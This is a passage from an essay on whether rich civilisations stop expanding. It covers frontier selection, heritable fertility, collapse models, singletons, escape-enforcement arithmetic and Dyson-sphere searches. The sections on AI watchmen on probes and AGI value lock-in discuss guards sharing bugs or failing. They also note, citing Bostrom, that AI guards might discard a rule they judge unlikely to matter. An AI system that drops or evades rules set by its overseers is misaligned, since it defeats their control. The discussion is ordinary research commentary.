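The speed limit greatly reduces the minority's holdings but makes almost no difference to the majority. By year 10,000, the expanders hold a few million stars, instead of the impossible 10<sup>32</sup> they would hold without the limit. But the limit starts to slow them only after about 3,150 years, when they already hold some 400 times as much as the majority. Their growth keeps slowing after that, while the majority doesn't grow at all. It slows further when the frontier reaches the upper and lower faces of the galaxy's flat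 disc, and from then on the number of stars they hold rises with the square of time. If the expanders eventually fill a galaxy of 10<sup>11</sup> stars, the majority's share will be about 10<sup>−11</sup>, the same as the expanders' initial share.

The cubic formula does matter for competition between expanders. Under exponential growth, a slightly faster group eventually leaves a slower one with a negligible share. At constant speeds, their shares settle at a fixed ratio, as long as each group has its own space to expand into. Hanson (1998) notes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that a wave of settlement moving at 79 per cent of another's speed covers about half as much volume, because 0.79<sup>3</sup> is 0.49. To keep a reasonable share, a civilisation would therefore have to expand, though it would not have to match the fastest group's speed.

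### Who ends up at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* asks what settlers would be like after selection had acted on them for a very long time. Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary, that each colony can act on its own values, and that whoever reaches an empty star first gets it. Colonies grow for a while and then launch "seeds", small craft that found new colonies. Let R be the resources a colony has gathered by launch, C the resources each seed takes, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds

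G = R/(CA)

new colonies on average, if the target stars are still empty.

Hanson's first result is that G, the factor by which the number of colonies at the leading edge grows each generation, equals 1. If G were 2, that number would double every generation. Some colonies could then launch seeds earlier or aim them further. Fewer of their seeds would survive, but they could still keep up their numbers while moving ahead of the other colonies, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. This continues until colonies at the front have no spare growth to exchange for speed, at which point a colony that launches a million seeds has about one success.

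These colonies would also use extraordinary amounts of resources to protect their seeds. Suppose that the danger per light-year is constant and one seed in a million survives. If a stronger seed halves the danger, its chance of survival rises to the square root of one in a million, which is one in a thousand. A colony would therefore do better with stronger seeds even if each took several hundred times as many resources to build.

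Settlers who kept back some resources for comfort would fall behind. Hanson compares colonisation to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He expects that colonists left behind the front would hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations, and that large resources that take a long time to exploit would go unused. He acknowledges that his model largely leaves out slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who might later use what remained.

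Bostrom drew a bleaker conclusion in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that unrestrained evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every form of being that people care about. Agents that used some of their resources for play, art or friendship would lose to agents that used everything to compete. Bostrom thought that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

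Reflective Disequilibrium replies that kinder settlers could compete almost equally well if they were patient. The post imagines "Locusts", who care only about spreading, and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians could spread as fast as possible first and create the happy lives later. Their probes would need only some extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. In infinite space this handicap would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go.

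Hanson commented under the post that the strategy would work but would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. *Space races* adds that Hanson's colonists make short journeys and so go through many generations. Sending probes directly to distant galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, would leave less opportunity for selection to change the settlers.

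This reply gives more reason for hope about the expanders' future, but it doesn't support the claim that abundance ends acquisition, because the Eudaimonians keep their values by expanding as fast as the Locusts do. People who stay at home don't benefit from the strategy.

### Whether people inherit a preference for large families

Humans provide a partial test of the second condition, inheritance. Birth rates have fallen as people have grown richer, but if selection is strong enough, the people who still want many children should eventually reverse the fall.

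In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) argue that fertility will rise in countries where birth rates have already fallen, whereas United Nations forecasts assume it will settle around a long-term average. In Collins and Page's model, children from larger families make up a growing share of the population and partly share their parents' tendency to have more children.

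How quickly fertility rises depends on how strongly children inherit their parents' fertility. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* reports an estimate, from a study of birth intervals, that genes account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in fertility. Suppose that equal numbers of couples have no children, one, two and three. The average couple has 1.5 children, but the average child comes from a family with 2.3, because larger families contribute more children. If children inherit 15 per cent of the difference, the next generation will have about 0.125 more children per couple. At that pace, fertility would return to replacement level in about five generations.

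Cultural change can easily outweigh an effect this small. Since the early 1960s, the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen by more than one per generation, which is about ten times as fast as this effect.

Parents also pass on religion, customs and expectations, so fertility can run in families for reasons other than genes. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist report in *Correlations in fertility across generations* that the association between parents' and children's fertility is substantial and growing. In a study of 40 developing countries, the economist Vogl finds that these associations strengthen as fertility approaches replacement level. The associations then raise average fertility, because women from large families make up more of the population.

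A group with many children still has to keep them in the group. If women in a group have f children on average, and a share ρ of the children adopt its way of life, the group grows only if

f × ρ > 2,

ignoring converts and early deaths. A group with three children per woman grows if it keeps 90 per cent of them, but it shrinks if it keeps 60 per cent. Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, whose paper is the subject of Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), built a model of this kind and fitted it to American and world data. In their simulations, groups with high fertility and high retention, especially religious communities, gain share until the total population grows again.

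*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long term population growth* disputes that such a recovery is inevitable. Fertility is falling even in high-fertility groups, and in some it is already below replacement. Inheritance is also imperfect, so a group can have large families and still lose too many of its children to the rest of society.

The record of forecasts so far favours the sceptics. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in birth rates in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. More than a decade later, the average in high-income countries is still well below replacement. In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, one of the two researchers behind the 2018 model has since accepted that it is fair to ask whether fertility will rebound above replacement at all.

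Selection is evidently pushing birth rates up, but nobody has shown that it will prevail over the next few centuries. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* suggests that today's low fertility could be "a temporary lull" in a longer cycle, and a lull of several centuries would be short compared with the time needed to settle the galaxy. A colony around another star might also keep its children more easily than a religious community does on Earth, because they would have no wider society nearby to join.

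### Fast growers that exhaust themselves

Selection could favour restraint if rapid growth were usually fatal, as Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. They cite Easter Island, where resource depletion probably contributed to a large fall in population. They also cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as an example of an intelligent population that has not grown exponentially. They think a civilisation might even fill the galaxy before collapsing.

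Some astronomers had already argued that selection works against expansion. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who wrote in 1984 that only civilisations that replaced material growth with "non-material goals" would survive the limits of their home systems. He also quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons capable of it. These arguments concern selection between whole civilisations, and they hold only if growth or aggression destroys nearly every expanding group before it founds others elsewhere.

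Wiley describes Colin McInnes's proposal that a civilisation would collapse once its population was growing faster than its territory could. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year and the frontier moved at a twentieth of the speed of light, the civilisation would reach this point at a radius of only 15 light-years.

But McInnes also described a way out. People at the frontier could keep multiplying while those in the settled regions behind them stopped once their star had no room for more. Such a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

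Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give a different reason to expect collapse. Their starting point is research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents and total energy use grow faster than population. If these rise as the power β of population, and β is about 1.2, a city with twice as many people produces about 2.3 times as much. The population N then follows

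dN/dt = aN<sup>β</sup> − bN,

where a measures what the city produces and b what its people need to maintain themselves. When β is greater than 1, a growing city would reach an infinite population in a finite time. It must therefore collapse or find a major innovation that resets its growth, and the time between the innovations it needs is proportional to 1/N<sup>β−1</sup>.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning humanity into one global city, which will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them. They call this "asymptotic burnout". A civilisation that foresaw the danger might give up growth in favour of stability, which they call "homeostatic awakening". At least at first, it would do so to avoid disaster, not because it was content with what it had.

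The required pace of innovation rises slowly with population, so the formula is less alarming than it first appears. With β at 1.2, a civilisation that now needed a major innovation every fifty years would need one every twenty-five years once its population had grown 32-fold, and one every five years once it had grown 100,000-fold. Wong and Bartlett think that β could rise as machines interact more with one another, which would bring the crisis much closer, but they admit that this is speculative.

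Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern found in cities may not apply to whole civilisations. Governments can learn from places that have already been through a crisis. Historical examples of collapse, such as Angkor and Babylon, also don't show humanity as a whole collapsing. When the Western Roman Empire fell, other kingdoms took over its resources, and the eastern half flourished. This matters for selection because the societies that survive a local collapse may be just as expansionist as the one that fell.

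Expansion could continue even if colonies often collapsed. Suppose a colony collapses with probability q before it can found any others, and otherwise founds m colonies. The average number of successors is m(1 − q). If m is 10 and 85 per cent of colonies collapse, each colony still has 1.5 successors on average, so the number of colonies tends to grow. The sustainability argument therefore holds only if collapse is nearly universal or spreads from one star to the next. Wiley doubts it would spread, because so little would travel between stars.

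The collapse of some colonies can even help others expand. In a model by Geoffrey Landis, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of wanting to found others, and those that do can end up trapped inside a shell of colonies that don't. Wiley reran the model with two changes. When colonies could die out, they left gaps in the shell that let the expanding colonies through. When each colony had a 1 per cent chance of changing its attitude at each step, some colonies in the shell began to expand. In Wiley's version, any chance of such a change, however small, is enough for settlers to reach every site eventually.

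Wiley's most direct answer to Haqq-Misra and Baum is that fast-expanding societies prevailed on Earth. Western civilisation, not the !Kung San, spread over much of the planet, and it did so without collapsing first. World population growth is now slowing without a collapse, which suggests that a society can expand quickly and then level off.

This example is some evidence, but it covers only a few centuries of one species' history, and an industrial civilisation could still collapse. Western expansion also relied heavily on conquering inhabited land, so it is a poor guide to how settlers would treat a contented people when empty stars were available. The example does show that a sustainable way of life can lose most of the territory to one that may not be sustainable.

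### Slow reproduction and cooperation

Selection can favour reproducing later or less often. A bird that lays fewer eggs may raise more surviving chicks because it can feed them all. Similarly, Hanson finds that if the danger per light-year is constant, colonies at the leading edge should wait to launch seeds until their growth at home begins to slow. While a colony is still growing quickly, another year at home gives it many more seeds to launch. The same holds for the first settlers, so a civilisation that intends to expand might stay in its home system for a long time and look contented.

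But slow reproduction is fitter only when it eventually leads to more descendants. Hanson's colonies wait so that they can expand more successfully later. A group that never leaves can hold more resources than the expanders only if the expanders die out or fail to establish themselves.

Cooperation can also be an advantage, and in Vallstrom's theory it is the main reason that rich civilisations stay small. Schwitzgebel agrees that evolution often rewards cooperation. He suggests that selection might favour benevolence, loyalty or artistic taste, and that superintelligent machines might work together on vast, beautiful projects. But civilisations with these traits could still expand. Settlers who trust one another can share designs, avoid wars and build larger fleets, so cooperation within a group may make it better at expanding. Cooperation limits expansion only if the groups agree to limit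 it and can deal with any group that breaks the agreement.

### Holding most resources without displacing the contented

A minority can come to hold nearly everything without taking anything from the majority. In the table, the contented people hold only 0.00002 per cent of the total after 10,000 years, but they still have the whole output of their star. They are no worse off if they care only about their own comfort, but they would mind if they cared about rank, because their share would have fallen from nearly everything to almost nothing.

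To displace those who stay home, the expanders would have to come back for the home star. At first they would have little reason to, because undefended, empty stars are available. That changes as the empty stars run out. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* predicts that even beings with no interest in reproducing will have to compete for resources with a growing population, most obviously if they stay near the crowded origin. Hanson, in a review on Overcoming Bias, also thinks it unlikely that people like us would remain rich, at peace and in control for long in a world of far more capable beings.

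A contented civilisation would have some advantages in defending itself. If it needed only a millionth of its star's output to live well, it could use the rest for defence without any loss of comfort. Attackers would have to cross light-years of space and could not easily combine the power of millions of scattered stars. A civilisation saving its energy for a colder era would be more exposed. One suggestion in the comments on Reflective Disequilibrium is that threatened settlers could quickly use up their resources on computation, leaving less to steal but giving up the benefits of waiting.

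The case against premise 3 (that no part of a civilisation is an exception) does not depend on whether the contented survive. Acquisition continues either way, because the expanders began as part of the same civilisation. Even a peaceful outcome would leave the contented with fewer choices. If their descendants wanted more room, or a distant refuge from a local disaster, they might find every star within reach already owned.

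## Whether a civilisation could keep all its members at home

Selection can favour expansion only if some groups want to leave more than others do and are free to go. A civilisation could remove the first condition by giving all its members the same motives, so that nobody wanted to leave, or the second by stopping anyone who tried. Enforcement would satisfy premise 3 of the claim, since a group that can't leave can't expand, but people would then stay home because of the enforcement rather than abundance.

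### A single decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. It doesn't need a government. If every advanced culture came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count them as a singleton.

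A singleton's members can still have very different goals, as citizens of a democracy do. It can suppress selection without changing anyone's mind by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function", which means changing which traits let a group grow. Suppose an ambitious group adds a fraction g to its holdings each year, and the singleton then takes a share τ of them. The group stops growing when

(1 + g)(1 − τ) = 1, or τ = g/(1 + g).

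A group that started with almost nothing and grew by 1 per cent a year could overtake a contented majority within a few thousand years. An annual tax of just under 1 per cent on the group's resources would stop this growth, even if its members remained ambitious.

The tax works only on people the singleton can reach, so a group that settles around another star keeps everything it gains. For this reason, Bostrom doesn't count a world government as a singleton if independent colonies exist within reach. A singleton that wants to suppress selection has to control who leaves.

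Hanson expects governments to want that control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a strong world government, a few centuries from now, that manages economic competition, overpopulation and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this by making their own rules. The government could try to rule them from home, but distant colonists couldn't wait years for approval of every decision. Hanson thinks it might ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. Its motive would be fear of losing control, which it could have even if its people were discontented.

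Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies. That trend took place on a planet nobody could leave, so it is weak evidence about what would happen once people could leave. Bostrom accepts that technology could make a singleton more or less likely, since surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a central authority while cryptography could hinder it.

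### Watching launches and workshops

Abundance makes launches harder to police. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes takes more energy than humanity now uses in a year and a half, so a civilisation that used energy at our rate would notice if anyone diverted that much. If ten billion people shared the Sun's whole output equally, each could collect that much in seven hours. A probe meant only for a nearby star would need far less. A civilisation that used its whole star therefore couldn't detect a launch from its energy accounts, and would have to watch what every member did.

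A government could watch the sites able to build probes. Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons programmes partly because enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and large plants. Factories for self-replicating probes might also be rare at first. But a probe that can copy itself from raw rock doesn't need a factory to make more, so anyone who stole one could build others away from the monitored sites. A government that refused to develop such machines would still have to stop everyone else from inventing them.

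Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a more thorough system, designed to govern expansion rather than prevent it. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI watchman, which would keep a decisive advantage over the colony the probe founded. The watchman would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligent systems, and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Enforcement has to be local because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy, and its inhabitants might not want the trouble of punishing it. A civilisation that wanted to keep everyone at home could give its watchman the simpler rule of allowing no launches, and would have only one planetary system to guard.

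Forethought calls for perfect reliability but admits that nobody can achieve it today. It also says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

### How rarely enforcement can fail

A government that bans expansion has to stop everyone who tries to leave, because one working self-replicating probe is enough for them to succeed. Hanson similarly argues that one lasting failure to restrain colonies can undo every success.

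If the chance of an escape is p each year, the chance of no escape in t years is (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>, which for small p is very close to e<sup>−pt</sup>. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses this formula for the chance that a galaxy has not yet produced a self-spreading technology of its own. For an even chance of no escape in a million years,

p = ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>,

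or about 7 in 10 million a year.

| Yearly chance of an escape | Chance of no escape in a million years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37 per cent |
| 7 in 10 million | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 10 million | 90 per cent |
| 1 in 100 million | 99 per cent |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly failure rate about 1,400 times lower than that of one that lasts a thousand years on average. To have an even chance of lasting the five billion years that the Sun will keep shining, it would need a rate 5,000 times lower still.

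A reader commenting on Hanson's post gave the example of North Korea, which has some of the world's strictest limits on leaving, yet some people still escape. The number of North Koreans arriving in South Korea fell from more than 2,900 in 2009 to 236 in 2024. Controls can evidently prevent most escapes, but a ban on expansion would have to prevent all of them. However, building a starship is much harder than crossing a guarded border, so such a ban may be easier to enforce.

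Several safeguards together could do far better than one. Suppose that somebody makes one serious attempt a year and that each safeguard misses 1 per cent of attempts. With three independent safeguards, one attempt in a million succeeds, and the civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years without an escape. A fourth raises this to 99 per cent. But if all four share a flaw that lets through one attempt in 10,000, about a hundred probes will escape over the million years. Forethought worries that its watchmen could share such a bug. Giving each star a different design would avoid a shared bug, but would also make it more likely that some star had a faulty design.

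Contentment would help because fewer people would try to leave. If somebody tried about once every 140 years, two of these safeguards would be enough to give the civilisation an even chance of keeping everyone at home for a million years.

The failure rate doesn't have to be this low from the start, as long as it keeps falling. If it begins at 1 in 10,000 a year and halves every thousand years, the expected number of escapes over all future time is about 0.14, which leaves an 87 per cent chance that nobody ever escapes. The civilisation would need guards that improved with experience and never stopped trying to prevent escapes.

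### Holding values fixed

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that machines could provide such guards. A civilisation with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could preserve a detailed record of almost any set of values and build institutions that would probably pursue those values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

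Preserving the record is the easier part. Suppose machines keep seven copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Every year, the machines restore each bit to the version most copies agree on, so they lose a bit only if it flips in at least four copies in the same year. The chance of this is about 35 × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>4</sup>, or 3.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. For a record of a trillion bits, the chance of losing any of them is about 3.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> a year, which is about 20,000 times lower than the rate that would give an even chance of losing at least one bit over a million years. This calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent.

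Applying the record is harder, because two faithful readers can disagree about a case that its writers never imagined. For example, a rule against expansion might not make clear whether it forbids an unmanned telescope two light-years from home. One remedy is to store digital copies of minds that understood the original aims and consult them about such cases.

The argument assumes that people can build this kind of AI and make it reliably pursue the goals they give it. It also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers would support the institution and let it defend itself, and that no alien civilisation would overpower it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. The same methods could also preserve a desire to expand.

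In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom gives a reason to expect an AI system to protect its goals, which is that it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But he notes that an agent might change its goals to make a promise credible to a trading partner, or because it wants to become more compassionate. It might also drop values that are very unlikely to matter, to save storage space. Guards that had seen no launch attempt for 100,000 years might discard the rule against launches for this reason, although this seems a minor danger because one rule would take up so little space.

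A civilisation that fixes its guards' values can let everyone else's values change. Without guards, it would have to rely on every member wanting to stay, which would be much harder. Even if people died only in accidents, a population of ten billion would need about 1.7 trillion newcomers over a million years to replace the dead. If each newcomer had a one-in-a-trillion chance of becoming both determined and able to leave, the chance that at least one did would be 82 per cent. To prevent this, the civilisation would have to edit its children's minds or keep the means of leaving away from them, and both are forms of enforcement.

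Permanent guards could also lock in a mistake. Bostrom warns that when a singleton goes bad, no rival society remains to overtake it, take in its refugees or offer a better example. Forethought accepts that a code could block moral progress if it is too hard to change, while rogue groups might rewrite it if it is too easy. Would-be leavers could therefore exploit any procedure for correcting the guards' values.

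### Guards beyond the home system

Even a singleton with no further wants of its own might expand to catch people who had escaped. Suppose a fugitive probe travels at speed v and has a head start of h years on a pursuer travelling at speed w, with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. The pursuer catches up at a distance from home of

vwh/(w − v) light-years.

If a fugitive left home ten years before its pursuer and travelled at a tenth of light speed, a pursuer at half of light speed would catch it after 1.25 light-years, well before the nearest star. If the fugitive travelled at half of light speed and the pursuer at 80 per cent, the pursuer would catch it after about 13 light-years, by which time the fugitive could have reached any of more than thirty stars. A pursuer could never catch a fugitive that travelled as fast as it did, and any pursuer would also have to find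 a small, dark object in interstellar space.

Posting guards at likely destinations in advance would be safer. Covering every star within 50 light-years would take about 1,900 posts, but a fugitive could aim for a star further away. A strict policy of keeping everyone at home could therefore end with a guard at every star in the galaxy. If the guards were small machines that left the stars' output unused, the civilisation would have spread very widely while acquiring almost nothing. The guards might also fail. Kipping cites simulations in which probes that hunted other probes generally did little to reduce the number of their targets.

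A singleton might also expand to forestall rivals it has not yet met. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a future in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so that the first owners could keep them indefinitely. If two civilisations 10,000 light-years apart both start expanding now at a tenth of light speed, they will meet halfway after 50,000 years. If one waits 100,000 years, the other will already have taken every star between them.

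If defence is easier than attack, a singleton that wants nothing beyond its own star would lose little by staying there, because it could protect its home. Its reason to expand early would be that its descendants might want more. If attack is easier than defence, the home star is in danger, and the singleton has a stronger reason to gather resources and set up distant outposts. Hanson accepts that a ban on expansion would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, but he suspects that rulers would give little weight to a meeting perhaps a billion years away.

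Expanding for safety makes it harder for a singleton to stay united. An order from the centre of the galaxy takes about 50,000 years to reach the edge, and each outpost is another place where enforcement can fail. For a network of a thousand outposts to have an even chance of lasting a million years without a failure, each outpost could fail no more than about 7 times in 10 billion years on average.

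Between galaxies, communication can end altogether. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, starts from the fact that a signal sent today can never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.6 billion light-years away, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a probe travels at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy at distance R, and n messages then pass back and forth in turn, the furthest such galaxy satisfies

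R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years.

Probes travelling at half the speed of light could eventually settle galaxies up to 8.3 billion light-years away, but only settlements within 5.5 billion light-years could send even one message home. About 70 per cent of the settled volume would lie beyond that limit. That share would be half if the probes travelled at 26 per cent of light speed, and it would approach seven-eighths as their speed approached that of light.

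Olson concludes that an agent concerned only with its home should stop expanding at the limit, because it would gain nothing from settlements farther out. Even within the limit, the agent could use distant resources only if settlers kept its values over cosmic times and distances. Distance therefore makes expansion harder to stop than to continue, because expansion can continue without shared values as long as the settlers of each galaxy have some reason of their own to settle the next.

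### Agreement between civilisations

If many civilisations exist, one that keeps its own members at home can't ensure that the others do the same. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying a motive that might explain one culture's behaviour to every culture of every species throughout the galaxy's history. The paper builds on Hart's objection to explanations that rely on lack of interest. If each of N civilisations independently has a chance s of never expanding, the chance that none expands is s<sup>N</sup>. With s at 99 per cent, this is 90 per cent for ten civilisations, 37 per cent for a hundred and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Wright and colleagues point out that anyone who replies that only a few civilisations have ever existed concedes Hart's conclusion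 that intelligent life is rare.

Civilisations might instead agree not to expand. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tested a similar idea, that aliens have agreed to leave Earth alone. He simulated civilisations that arose at random times in a ring around the galaxy's centre. A new civilisation joined an existing group if its lifetime overlapped with that of the group's founding civilisation, and if the founder's signals could reach the newcomer's planet before it arose, so that it knew the group's rules from the start. Otherwise it started its own group.

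Most settings produced several groups. With 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average, but Forgan concludes overall that they would all have to last much longer than a million years. They would also have to arise close together in time, because otherwise many would die out before others appeared. Forgan considers such timing unlikely. Gamma-ray bursts might reset evolution on many planets at once, but their effects would not reach across the whole ring. Even one extremely long-lived early civilisation did not unite the galaxy.

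The simulation covers only what civilisations know when they first appear. Forgan allows that groups could agree later, or that a powerful group could force its rules on the others. A galaxy-wide ban on expansion would then face the same enforcement problem as a ban at home, but over much greater distances.

Gros avoids the need for permanent agreement by letting civilisations change their minds. Let E be the number of expanding civilisations in a galaxy and S the number of stagnant ones. Then

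dE/dt = (g − e<sub>E</sub> − c<sub>E</sub>)E + c<sub>S</sub>S + b<sub>E</sub>

dS/dt = c<sub>E</sub>E − (e<sub>S</sub> + c<sub>S</sub>)S + b<sub>S</sub>.

Here g is the rate at which an expanding civilisation founds colonies, the e's are extinction rates and the b's are the rates at which new civilisations arise. Expanding civilisations stagnate at the rate c<sub>E</sub>, and stagnant ones resume expansion at the rate c<sub>S</sub>. Gros treats each colony as a separate civilisation that need not inherit its founders' drive to expand. If expanding civilisations stagnate quickly enough, the total number of civilisations levels off, and many can exist without filling the galaxy.

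This happens when

g < e<sub>E</sub> + c<sub>E</sub> × q, with q = e<sub>S</sub>/(e<sub>S</sub> + c<sub>S</sub>),

where q is the chance that a stagnant civilisation dies out before it resumes expansion. Suppose that an expanding civilisation founds a colony every 10,000 years, stagnates after 5,000 years on average and never dies out while expanding. It then founds half a colony in each period of expansion. If stagnation always ends in extinction, the number of civilisations stays limited. If more than half of stagnant civilisations resume expansion, it grows without limit.

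Gros's model therefore offers limited support for the idea that abundance ends acquisition. If stagnant civilisations never died out, q would be zero and their pauses would only delay growth. Similarly, in Wiley's simulation, settlers eventually reached every site if there was any chance that attitudes would change. A comfortable, well-protected civilisation should be especially unlikely to die out, so for abundance to end its growth, it would have to be even less likely to regain interest in expansion than to die out.

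The model applies better to settlers than to machines. Gros points out that human societies, including colonies, have changed considerably in character within a few thousand years. Kipping distinguishes such settlers from self-replicating probes, which might carry on even if preferences at home changed.

Wright and colleagues' objection is weaker if the same causes shape every civilisation's motives, because their choices are not independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some common cause keeps all civilisations at home, and that otherwise each has an independent 90 per cent chance of staying. The chance that all of a hundred civilisations stay is then about 20 per cent. Without the possible common cause, it would be less than 1 in 30,000.

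Advanced minds might all stay at home because they discover the same moral truths, but we can't count on this if Bostrom is right that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. A shared danger is a more plausible reason, because it would matter to civilisations with very different goals. If distant colonies usually turned against their founders, for example, most civilisations would have a reason not to found any. They would hold back out of fear, however rich they were. But the danger would not deter a group that cared more about spreading than about what happened to its home.

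## What the lack of visible alien civilisations shows

If advanced civilisations usually lose interest in expanding, the galaxy could contain many of them and still look empty. But it would look just as empty if civilisations were extremely rare, if travel between stars were too hard, or if expanding civilisations were difficult to see. How much we can infer about motives therefore depends on what astronomers have looked for and how many civilisations there were to find.

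### Waste heat from whole galaxies

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation using energy on a huge scale must eventually give it off as heat. Suppose it surrounds stars with swarms of solar collectors, now called Dyson spheres, which catch a fraction α of a galaxy's starlight. The galaxy then loses that fraction of its starlight and gains the same amount of infrared radiation. Collectors at 300 K, a warm room temperature, glow most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, twenty times that of visible light.

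James Annis made the first search of this kind in 1999. He checked 163 galaxies and found none that had lost more than about three-quarters of its starlight. NASA's WISE satellite later mapped the whole sky in infrared, and in 2014 Wright and colleagues worked out how to use its data to look for waste heat. In 2015, a team led by Roger Griffith that included Wright surveyed about 100,000 galaxies. None was bright enough in infrared for a civilisation to be using more than 85 per cent of its starlight. Fifty were bright enough for a civilisation to be using more than half, but their infrared probably comes mostly from dust warmed by young stars.

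A limit of 85 per cent would miss a civilisation that used half of its galaxy's starlight. Olivia Curtis therefore led a study with Wright and colleagues, published in August 2026, that used measurements at 24 wavelengths to model the stars, gas, dust, central black hole and possible collectors of 129 nearby galaxies. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to the data. It could detect collectors that caught 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that no longer form stars, and about 20 per cent in dusty spirals like the Milky Way. They found no evidence of collectors in any of the 129 galaxies. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have collectors that catch a quarter of their starlight.

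That bound is loose because the sample is small. If a survey of N galaxies finds nothing, the true share is probably below 3/N, since at a share of 3/N the chance of finding nothing would be (1 − 3/N)<sup>N</sup>, or about 5 per cent. For 129 galaxies this gives 2.3 per cent, and the published figure is slightly higher because the method would miss some swarms. For 100,000 galaxies it gives 0.003 per cent, but only for civilisations that use more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

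*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) reports upper limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent on the share of starlight that alien collectors could be capturing, based on about 20,000 galaxies. Wright and colleagues object that these figures come from comparing a typical galaxy's infrared with the Milky Way's starlight instead of measuring each galaxy separately. The sample also leaves out galaxies with infrared colours like those of active black holes or intense star formation, which a galaxy full of collectors could also have.

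All these searches would miss a civilisation that stayed at home. Wright and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on the region around the Sun. The astronomer would confidently detect humanity only after people had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 16 to 33 light-years. A distant galaxy could contain a million civilisations, each using the whole output of one star, and still look natural.

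Most of the searches look for collectors at temperatures between about 100 and 600 K, but a civilisation that wanted efficient computing might keep its machines much colder. *Slysh haloes* (2026) points out that such cold waste heat would appear at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio, where searches have left a gap. In 2016, Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies for an extreme case, a galaxy wrapped entirely in material barely warmer than the cosmic background radiation, and found none.

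### Enclosed stars in the Milky Way

Searches within the Milky Way can detect a single enclosed star. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. About 320,000 had usable measurements in the two infrared bands where collectors would be brightest. The researchers compared these stars with 220,745 models of collectors at 100 to 700 K that caught at least a tenth of their star's light. After further checks, 368 stars remained. The researchers then inspected the images by eye and rejected all but seven, usually because light from another object had blended with the star's.

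All seven were red dwarfs, small, dim stars that rarely have so much warm dust around them. Follow-up work has found ordinary explanations for most of them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence that light from background objects contaminated the measurements of candidates B and C, and weaker evidence of the same for A. Radio observations had already shown that the infrared light near candidate G came from a distant galaxy with an active black hole.

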